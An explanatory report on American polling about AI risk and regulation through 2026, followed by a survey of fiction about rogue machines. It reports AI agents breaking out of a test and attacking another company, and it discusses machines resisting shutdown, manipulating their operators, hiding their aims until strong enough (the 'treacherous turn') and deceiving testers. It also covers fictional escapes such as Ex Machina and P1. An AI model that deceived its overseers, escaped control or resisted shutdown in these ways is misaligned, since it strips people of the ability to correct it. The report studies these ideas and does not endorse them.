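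Gallup and Bentley University have asked whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac asks whether it will do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

| Repeated question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
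| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

Whether worry has been rising depends on the starting point. Two of the three series show a clear increase since 2025, which is as far back as Quinnipiac's question goes. Gallup's and Pew's figures are almost the same as in 2023. Gallup's series suggests that people became less worried about AI for a while and then more worried again, though Pew's shows little sign of this.

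Worry about jobs has grown more steadily. In June 2026, 71% of adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's 2026 polling, 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier.

Fear of extinction from AI seems to have dipped before it rose. YouGov (2023) found that 46% of Americans were concerned about it in April 2023 and 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported that the share was 36% in late 2024, in a survey of 1,110 adults with the same wording. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the share among liberals at 61% in 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

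### After July and September 2026

Evidence is mixed on whether Americans became more worried after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July and the heads of two AI companies called for a slowdown in September.

Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life is the most useful here because the pollster asked it before and after the July disclosure. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% in March to 53% in September, which is no real change. But a person could become much more afraid of runaway AI agents without expecting to encounter one in daily life. In Gallup's monthly question about the most important problem, the share naming technology went from under 0.5% to 1%. Because of rounding, the actual increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about one and a half points.

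Other pollsters did see a change. YouGov, polling for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, titled its report *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, and Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reported that a larger share than before worried that AI was moving too fast. But the sharp increases Pew highlighted were in the shares expecting AI to harm the environment and schools, concerns that have little to do with a rogue agent in a test environment. Young adults drove both increases.

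Americans probably became more negative about AI during 2026, but it is hard to attribute the change to the Hugging Face incident. None of the poll series in the table includes a question about losing control of AI. To measure the incident's effect, a pollster would have needed to ask such a question shortly before 21 July and again shortly after.

### Party, age and use of AI

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. In a YouGov poll that month, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

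Rutgers surveys found that confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%. A plausible reason is that the president was a Democrat during the first survey and a Republican who had embraced the AI industry during the last, though the survey wasn't designed to test this. The parties are closer on policy. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

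The total in Pew's series has been steady, but concern has risen among adults under 30 and fallen among those aged 50 to 64. In 2023, 42% of the younger group were more concerned than excited, compared with 59% of the older group. By June 2026 the figures were 55% and 47%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Figures for a single age group are less precise than those for the whole sample, but changes of 12 or 13 points are probably too large to be chance. Gallup also found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who said AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year.

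General concern about AI differs little between generations. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 81% of millennials, 79% of Generation X and 82% of baby boomers were very or somewhat concerned. Only the oldest group, born before 1946, was noticeably less concerned, at 72%.

Frequent users of AI seem to be about as worried about it as other people, or more worried. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, almost the same as the 50% of all adults. In YouGov's early survey on extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Using AI may make its power more vivid, or people who already follow the subject may be quicker to try the tools. A survey taken at a single time cannot show which explanation is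 right.

### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more hopeful than the public about some effects of AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that in research Pew published in 2025, 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public.

The experts presumably know more about what AI can do, but they are not neutral, because they chose to work on it and many of them earn a good living from it. A software engineer whose work has become easier and a call-centre worker who expects to lose their job may both be right about their own prospects.

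This gap is about work and doesn't show that experts are equally relaxed about losing control of AI. The limited polling of people close to the technology gives no sign that familiarity removes the fear of extinction. In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported, 36% of all adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In YouGov's survey on technology in general, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end humanity, about the same as the 41% of all adults.

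Neither group is made up of AI experts, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge. The Rutgers researchers asked people whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. Among daily AI users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they judged 49% of the statements correctly. The average for all adults was 48%, about what guessing would produce.

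## What rules Americans want, and why

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In October 2026, 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling group, but it found majorities for more regulation among Republicans (61%), frequent AI users (62%) and people who love the technology (57%). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a similar result from early 2026, when 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% said the government had done too little.

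Survey questions about particular rules are more informative than questions about "more regulation," which could mean anything from labels on fake videos to a ban on superintelligence.

### Support for each kind of rule

The figures below come from Quinnipiac's September poll and four other surveys. For *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025), University of Maryland researchers had 1,202 adults read arguments for and against each proposal before giving an opinion. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) covers 1,007 likely voters. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey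 of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette.

| Demand | What the pollster asked about | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies telling the government how they trained AI that makes important decisions about people (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) | 74% |
| Independent safety standards | Companies having to meet them, even if this slows development (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 86% |
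| Approval before release | AI that makes important decisions about people having to pass a government-run test (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) | 79% |
| Approval before release | A formal review process (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 65% |
| Slowdown | Slowing down, as one of four options (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 47% |
| Pause | Stopping work on powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety, as one of the same four options (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 30% |
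| Pause | An immediate pause until advanced AI is demonstrably safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025) | 64% |
| Ban on superintelligence | No superhuman AI until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, or no superhuman AI ever (Future of Life Institute, 2025) | 64% |
| Ban on superintelligence | Opposition to companies building it (Mousicos, September 2026) | 58% |

A stricter rule is sometimes more popular than a looser one. In the Maryland survey, compulsory government tests had slightly more support than disclosure to the government, perhaps because some people doubt that paperwork achieves much. Disclosure to the public was a little more popular, and 80% wanted labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos.

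The two figures for a pause are 34 points apart, although the policies are almost the same. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, which many people who would accept a pause presumably prefer. A CBS News poll that month also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute described superhuman AI to its respondents and asked about the technology's benefits and risks. It published the results three days before its statement calling for a ban.

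The figures on superintelligence can overstate support for a ban. A person can oppose a company's project without wanting to make it illegal, and the institute's 64% includes people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe. The institute reported these groups separately for "expert-level" AI, which is less powerful. 17% said nobody should ever develop it, and 40% wanted a halt until developers could show that it was safe and controllable. Only a minority therefore supported a permanent ban on that kind of AI, even in a poll by a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

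### How firm the support is

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59%, for national-security tests of the most capable models, to 78%, for mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation. No more than 24% took the opposing side on any question.

The institute campaigns for regulation. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) quotes an executive of the AI Policy Network, the lobby group, as concluding from the results that "we need AI legislation now". The institute sometimes worded its questions in ways that favored its side. In the question that produced the 78%, the standards would stop people from making bioweapons with AI and stop AI from evading human control, while the alternative left users responsible for any illegal activity. Only 8% chose the alternative, which is unsurprising given that wording. In a more balanced question,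 respondents preferred standards led by the government to standards led by companies, by 62% to 24%.

The institute's highest figure was the 86% who supported a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, in response to a question that asked people only to agree or disagree. Another agree-or-disagree question combined two claims, that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Some of the 84% who agreed may have believed only one of them.

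Its results on banning AI are more useful because they show how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. When people chose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was compulsory standards, only 21% chose the ban. Most people who preferred a ban to no regulation seem to want some kind of control, and to have chosen the strictest kind only because no other was offered.

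Most people also still support regulation after hearing the case against it. The University of Maryland reported that 59% to 69% of people in the 2025 survey found the arguments against testing, audits and disclosure convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Most of them must still have supported the rules, since 74% to 79% of the whole sample did. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the same research programme, reports that the arguments in favour convinced larger majorities. However, experts on both sides had checked that the survey's briefings were fair, whereas voters in a real campaign would hear more from whichever side bought more advertising.

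### What people would give up

When Quinnipiac asked about independent standards, it mentioned slower development as a drawback, and 86% still said yes. But most Americans think AI is moving too fast, so slower development is not much of a drawback to them.

The main argument that Trump and others make against strict rules is that America would lose ground to China, so this is a more serious test of public support. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option didn't mention that America might fall behind. Change Research, a polling company, included that risk when it polled 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority still preferred stricter rules (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means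 Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less keen, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

Voters care about competing with China on AI, but they seem to care more about safety. In an earlier Change Research poll, a majority wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, in which slightly under half of adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to focus on competing with China, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control.

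A *conjoint experiment* tests priorities less directly. Researchers show people pairs of imaginary policies whose features vary at random, then use their choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Each policy favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and was either national or international. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that favoured safety than one that favoured innovation (about 56% against 44%). This gap was about four times the effect of either of the other features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety.

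A split of 56 to 44 is much closer than 8 to 2, partly because people were weighing several features at once. It may be the more realistic measure, since real bills also have several features. The experiment was limited to AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and to choices between two forms of regulation.

The polls show that voters will accept setbacks for the AI industry or for the country's position in the world, which are easier to accept than personal losses. None of the poll questions involved voters giving up something of their own, such as a useful AI product, cheaper medical care or a job at an AI company.

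Demand for regulation also matters more to politicians if voters consider AI a priority. When Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7% included AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. This rapid rise brought AI level with crime and taxes, but still far below inflation, which 61% chose.

### Polls from the technology industry

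TechNet, a network of technology chief executives, was arguing for pre-emption, which means a national law that overrides state laws, when it commissioned a poll from the polling company Morning Consult in November 2025. TechNet (2025) reported that 75% of voters preferred a single national policy on AI development. The same month, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reported a YouGov poll in which 57% opposed letting Congress block state AI rules and 19% supported it.

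The two polls seem to conflict because they asked different questions. TechNet asked about having one national policy, which sounds tidy, while the institute asked about using a military spending bill to take power away from the states, which sounds underhand. A person could want national rules and also want to keep state rules until the national ones exist. When the AI Policy Institute offered this option in June 2026, half of voters chose it. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating AI. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 52% thought the federal government should take the lead and 15% thought the states should, but a third were unsure. TechNet's result is therefore probably right, but it shows only which government voters prefer to regulate AI, not that they want AI left unregulated.

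### Why people want rules

When pollsters ask people to rate reasons for concern about AI one at a time, most reasons get a majority, so it is hard to tell which matter most. Navigator got this result with its own list, then asked people to choose two. Safety and security came first with 44%, followed by the economy and effects on society with 35% each. But Navigator's safety category combined cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity, so some people who chose it may have been thinking only of scams.

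The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks the reasons down further, though it had adults rate them rather than rank them. It gives the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on each of 13 areas over the next ten years. That share was highest for personal privacy (69%), followed by children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of news and information online (51%). Only 38% expected AI to make household utility costs worse, though a quarter weren't sure. The 13 areas did not include loss of control.

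AP-NORC found that roughly 8 in 10 adults thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But a truck driver in rural Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders in person that his main concern was losing work, including his own job, and that he could picture "a train of self-driving trucks" on the local motorway.

Loss of control is a more prominent concern when people are asked about superintelligence. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. When the Future of Life Institute asked people to rate reasons against developing advanced AI, the highest-rated were human extinction, people becoming feeble and dependent, and the concentration of power. The institute had just described superhuman AI to them, so the ratings are weak evidence of what worries them day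 to day. Fear of losing control probably explains more of the opposition to superintelligence than concerns about jobs, privacy and children's safety do, but less of the general demand for AI rules.

Many people also distrust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 74% were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies.

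Across seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link between distrust of technology companies and support for regulation, once they allowed for other differences. Occupation made no clear difference either, and people outside the workforce wanted rules about as much as people with jobs. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation. This is a correlation and may not hold in the United States alone, but it suggests that people want rules mainly because they think AI is dangerous, whatever they think of the companies.

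### The data centre votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict the construction of data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The AI industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

Votes are in one way better evidence than polls, because they have consequences that poll answers don't. A town that turns away a data centre may lose tax revenue and construction jobs. But these towns were not a random sample of the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry.

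Most accounts of the campaigns describe local grievances. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility bills and pollution. In Texas, several winning Democrats had campaigned against data centres, which receive a sales tax exemption projected to cost $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that rural voters connected such subsidies with the closure of their schools. Polling found similar concerns. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in March 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre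 in their community, and that 72% of opponents cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

The best evidence that the votes were about something other than fear of AI comes from Annenberg, which interviewed mostly the same people twice. Between early spring and midsummer 2026, opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. If growing fear of AI had caused this, their views of AI should have changed too. But the share who thought AI would be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%, changes small enough to be chance. Opposition to local data centres was also nearly as common among people who used AI often (60%) as among those who hadn't used it in the past month (64%).

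The AI Policy Institute's June survey provides some evidence on the other side. When respondents had to choose between banning data centres in their area and allowing them with no special rules for AI, 57% chose the ban. Support fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules. Those rules would do nothing about noise or water, so about a third of the support for a ban seems to depend on what the AI does. However, the rules also included job protections such as retraining, so some of these people may have been worried about work. This would fit Amodei's view that hostility to data centres is largely economic anxiety.

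The votes are strong evidence that many communities don't want data centres and that opposition to the AI industry can win elections, but weak evidence that voters fear losing control of AI. Whether or not they fear superintelligence, people could vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills, or for one because their town needs the money.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Nearly half (48%) chose independent experts outside government and industry, and a third chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, were each chosen by 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. The Future of Life Institute also found that international scientific organisations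 were popular, just ahead of national government agencies.

Independent experts cannot fine a company or block a product unless a government gives them the power, and most voters doubt the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In a Fox News poll from early 2026, 63% lacked confidence in it, about the same share as in 2023, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Confidence depends partly on who is in power, since 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident.

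People who doubt the regulator may still want regulation because they think the companies would do worse. In Gallup's 2026 polling, only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

Americans are divided about international rules. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters wanted the country to coordinate AI regulation with others, while 49% wanted it to act independently. Coordination was favored by 6 in 10 Democrats, and acting independently by 6 in 10 Republicans. Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had no clear preference either.

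Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of it. Labow reported that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party would do a good job. When Fox News gave voters only the two parties to choose from in April, the Democrats led by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026). Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled eight issues better or worse. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, more than on any other issue.

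## Stories about rogue machines

The oldest known story about something like AI is in Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE. In it, the god Hephaestus has golden attendants who can think, speak and work, and they behave well. In another legend, Hephaestus makes Talos, a bronze giant that does its job of throwing stones at pirates. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report based on workshops with more than 150 experts, describes darker stories from medieval Europe, in which scholars such as Roger Bacon had built a bronze head that could answer any question. These stories ended badly, sometimes with a frightened layperson destroying the head.

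One analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the workshops, found that control, or the loss of it, keeps coming up in films about AI.

### The main plots

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a young scientist abandons the creature he has brought to life, and it kills people close to him. The creature's revenge became the model for stories about robots, though it is flesh and blood. The writer Isaac Asimov called the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex". He thought this fear unreasonable, since engineers build safety features into other dangerous tools, and gave his fictional robots built-in laws, starting with a ban on harming humans. Many of his plots depend on these laws going wrong. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that a 100-page US Navy report referred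 to the laws, although they are only "a storytelling device".

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the origin of the word "robot", artificial workers rebel against their masters and kill every human except one. *Enslaved Minds*, an article on AI and slavery, uses the play to ask whether intelligent machines would be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were.

Other fictional machines do harm by obeying. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) have orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". As Muehlhauser recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), they therefore interfere in everything people do and lobotomise anyone who resists. HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a less obvious example. Wilks calls HAL "malign" in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), and the film does little to explain why it kills most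 of the crew. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year as the film, HAL has orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, which conflicts with its basic design as an accurate source of information. It begins to malfunction, and starts killing when it faces disconnection.

During the Cold War, writers imagined machines with military power. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by Dennis Feltham Jones, the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer, which joins up with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to make both countries obey. In a sense it follows its orders, because its job was to prevent war. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a computer system called Skynet becomes sentient and tries to exterminate humanity. The Spectator's *The balance of power between humans and machines* contrasts Skynet with the Minds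 in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, superintelligent machines that do all the work and leave people free for art and extreme sports.

In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot named Ava tricks a visiting programmer into helping it escape, then leaves him locked inside the building. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program spreads by breaking into computers and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

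### Why hopes and fears come in pairs

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. They treat control as the link between each hope and its fear. An army of intelligent weapons, for example, is a comfort to its owners as long as they control it.

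*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, then tested the scheme in an online survey of 1,078 British adults. The table gives the results for the four fears.

| Hope | Matching fear | Had heard of the fear | Concerned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets people live forever | Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 13% | 38% |
| Ease: computers do more of people's tasks | Obsolescence: machines replace people | 55% | 51% |
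| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | Alienation: people prefer AI to one another | 20% | 51% |
| Dominance: AI provides smarter weapons | Uprising: computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% |

The idea of a rogue machine was therefore familiar, but less familiar than the idea of machines taking people's jobs. The survey's description of an uprising did not mention violence, so some of the 45% may have been worried about something much milder than Skynet.

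Respondents were also more concerned than excited about two of the supposed hopes, the perfect friend (30% concerned, 11% excited) and smarter weapons (34% concerned, 17% excited). Cave and colleagues conclude that many people see the same scenario behind the hopeful and frightening versions. Dihal suggests in a lecture description that a machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil people's hopes, and that those qualities would also give it the autonomy to refuse. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had earlier made much the same point about slavery in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

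### How the plots compare with the technical warnings

Several people who gave technical reasons to fear intelligent machines also drew on fiction. In 1951 Alan Turing referred to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would eventually take control. Wiener used *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. The mathematician I. J. Good remarked in 1965 that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Wilks argues that science fiction also helped to revive the fear in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Drawing on fiction doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check how much of the fiction is in the warnings.

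The machines in Wiener's and Bostrom's examples do harm without malice. Wiener describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making a huge stock of unsaleable bottles. In his more alarming example, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI meant to make its sponsor happy gives good advice and earns money until it is intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Such machines are very close to Williamson's robots and nothing like Skynet.

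Some critics still read hostility into Bostrom's argument. *Malevolent superintelligence?*, an opinion piece in City AM, says he believes that intelligent machines "will be hostile to us". A critic in Quillette (2024) describes the argument more accurately, as the possibility that a superintelligence might let people die through neglect while it used the world's resources for something else. This critic thinks Bostrom's premises treat a machine as if it were a person, but the critic's own suggestion, that a curious superintelligence might keep a populated Earth as an "organism lab", also gives the machine a rather human motive.

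A machine also doesn't need a humanoid body to be dangerous. The machine in Bostrom's scenario is software that its developers test in a sandbox. HAL, Colossus and P1 have no human form either, but robots are more common on screen. The Royal Society says this is because films need something to look at, actors are good at playing humans, and writers often imagine machines doing human jobs. These films may have affected what people think AI is. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. People who expect a robot could easily overlook a program that does damage through a network.

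The war in the *Terminator* films is obvious to everyone, but in the technical warnings, the operators may see nothing wrong until it is too late. Wiener's reason is that a machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so they don't know when to switch it off. OpenAI was in a similar position in July 2026, when its alarm took eleven days to go off.

Bostrom describes a scenario he calls the "treacherous turn", in which an AI hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them. For years, smarter AI systems cause fewer accidents, so people learn to associate intelligence with safety. A new system behaves well in every test because it is still too weak to get what it wants by force, and its developers release it. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating. The novel *The Adolescence of P1* had this plot in 1977, 37 years before Bostrom's book.

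Turing expected that once machine thinking began, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that this would happen through what people now call recursive self-improvement. Some fictional machines take over just as quickly, and Colossus is in charge soon after its makers switch it on. But the human resistance in *The Terminator* fights for decades, presumably because a long war makes a better film than a quick defeat.

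The stories resemble the warnings most closely when a machine resists being switched off. HAL kills when the crew plan to disconnect it, and in *Terminator 2* (1991) Skynet attacks because its operators try to shut it down. Wilks recalls Turing's suggestion that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Good argued in 1970 that this might not work. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Good's machine recommends its own operators, arranges for them to be well paid, chooses older men who aren't afraid of losing their jobs, and finally replaces them with robots.

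Almost any goal gives a machine some reason to stay on, even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish its task if it is off. Bostrom adds an exception that film-makers have mostly missed, which is that an AI might let its developers shut it down if it calculated that they would give its successor a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that they trusted the next system more.

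Films often end with a person beating the machine. An astronaut disconnects HAL, and the heroine of *The Terminator* crushes the robot in a hydraulic press. This ending is probably the most misleading part of these stories, because it suggests that brave people will get a second chance. In Bostrom's scenario, attempts to stop the AI fail once it has a decisive advantage, and Wiener advised people to be sure of the machine's purpose before starting it. *R.U.R.*, *Colossus* and *Ex Machina* are less comforting, since the machines win or escape.

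Good thought that building an ultraintelligent machine could end well or badly. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He also called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people who quote Good nearly always leave out both the opening claim and this condition, which makes the paper look like a simple prophecy of doom or a simple promise.

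### Whether the stories help

Supporters of these stories can cite nuclear power as a precedent. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought frightening images of nuclear disaster had been partly useful because they encouraged people in the field to take safety seriously. Stories also help experts and the public talk to each other by giving them shared examples. Wiener could use "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" to explain a problem in control engineering because readers already knew the tale.

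The same report warns that false fears can lead to rules that stifle useful technology or deal with problems that never arise. Dramatic stories may also draw attention away from biased decisions and loss of privacy, which are harder to put in a film. British newspapers often illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator, and according to Cave and colleagues, tabloids do this even with fairly harmless AI news. The anthropologist Beth Singler complains in *From Homer to HAL* that most of these stories are by and for young white men and that this influences AI researchers and their work.

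The number of stories about rogue machines is no guide to how likely the danger is. Conflict holds an audience's attention better than a perfect world does, so writers would choose disasters even if experts expected none. Studios also prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain why there were six *Terminator* films by 2019.

The Royal Society's 2018 report objected that many stories about AI were about things "decades if not centuries away". That objection is weaker now, because by 2026 AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company. However, *The Terminator* would have prepared people poorly for these agents, which had no bodies and no apparent hatred of anyone.

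How useful these stories are depends a lot on which ones people remember. A legislator who had read *With Folded Hands* might ask what goal a system has and who can change it. Someone who knew only *The Terminator* might ask whether the system is conscious or hates people, and feel reassured if the answer is no.

### Is the rogue machine a Western figure?

Japan is the usual counterexample. The Royal Society contrasts the Terminator, which most often represents intelligent machines in Britain, with its Japanese equivalent, a podgy blue robot cat called Doraemon. Astro Boy, the hero of a manga that ran from 1952 to 1968, is a friendly robot. Tetsujin-28, from a popular 1956 manga, is a remote-controlled giant, so the wrong person could misuse it but it could not rebel. Japanese stories mostly give AI a body, as Western ones do, but tend to present it as a friend or a tool and less often as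 a servant. Cave and colleagues report that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than the British about having an AI friend.

This difference might explain why revolts are so common in Western stories, since a servant has a reason to rebel that a friend doesn't. The Royal Society's report suggests that colonial history also plays a part. Colonial powers justified ruling other peoples by claiming to be more intelligent, and the colonizers' descendants may fear that a more intelligent machine would treat them the same way. This idea is plausible but hard to test, but Butler's worry was about evolution. In 1863 he wrote that machines would succeed humans as the dominant beings on Earth, and he called on people to destroy every machine.

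Older tales of disobedient creations also exist outside the West. In the *Liezi*, a Chinese Taoist text, a craftsman presents a king with an artificial man that sings and dances, then winks at the women of the court. The furious king is ready to execute the craftsman, who takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather and wood. In the *Arabian Nights*, which Wiener also cites, a fisherman frees a genie from a jar and learns that it has sworn to kill whoever released it. The fisherman then tricks it back into the jar.

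Western stories also have plenty of obliging machines, from Hephaestus's golden attendants to C-3PO, the robot translator in *Star Wars*. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem invented Golem XIV, a supercomputer that disobeys its makers and stops helping them win wars because it considers war illogical (Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*).

Cave and Dihal drew their scheme from English-language Western stories, so it can't settle the matter. They later edited *Imagining AI*, a collection with chapters on Japan, South Korea, China, Africa and the Middle East, which came out of a four-year project on how different cultures see the risks and benefits of AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cave directs, emphasises how varied those visions are. The hostile robot seems more prominent in the English-speaking West than in Japan, but a few famous characters are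 weak evidence about whole cultures. The technical argument doesn't depend on these cultural differences, because Wiener's bottle factory would overproduce in any country.

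## Whether stories and news coverage change what people believe

Many people know stories about rogue machines and many fear advanced AI, but the stories may not have caused the fear. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films like *The Terminator* more than other people do, so a survey that finds more fear among fans of such films doesn't show which came first.

### How a story could change someone's mind

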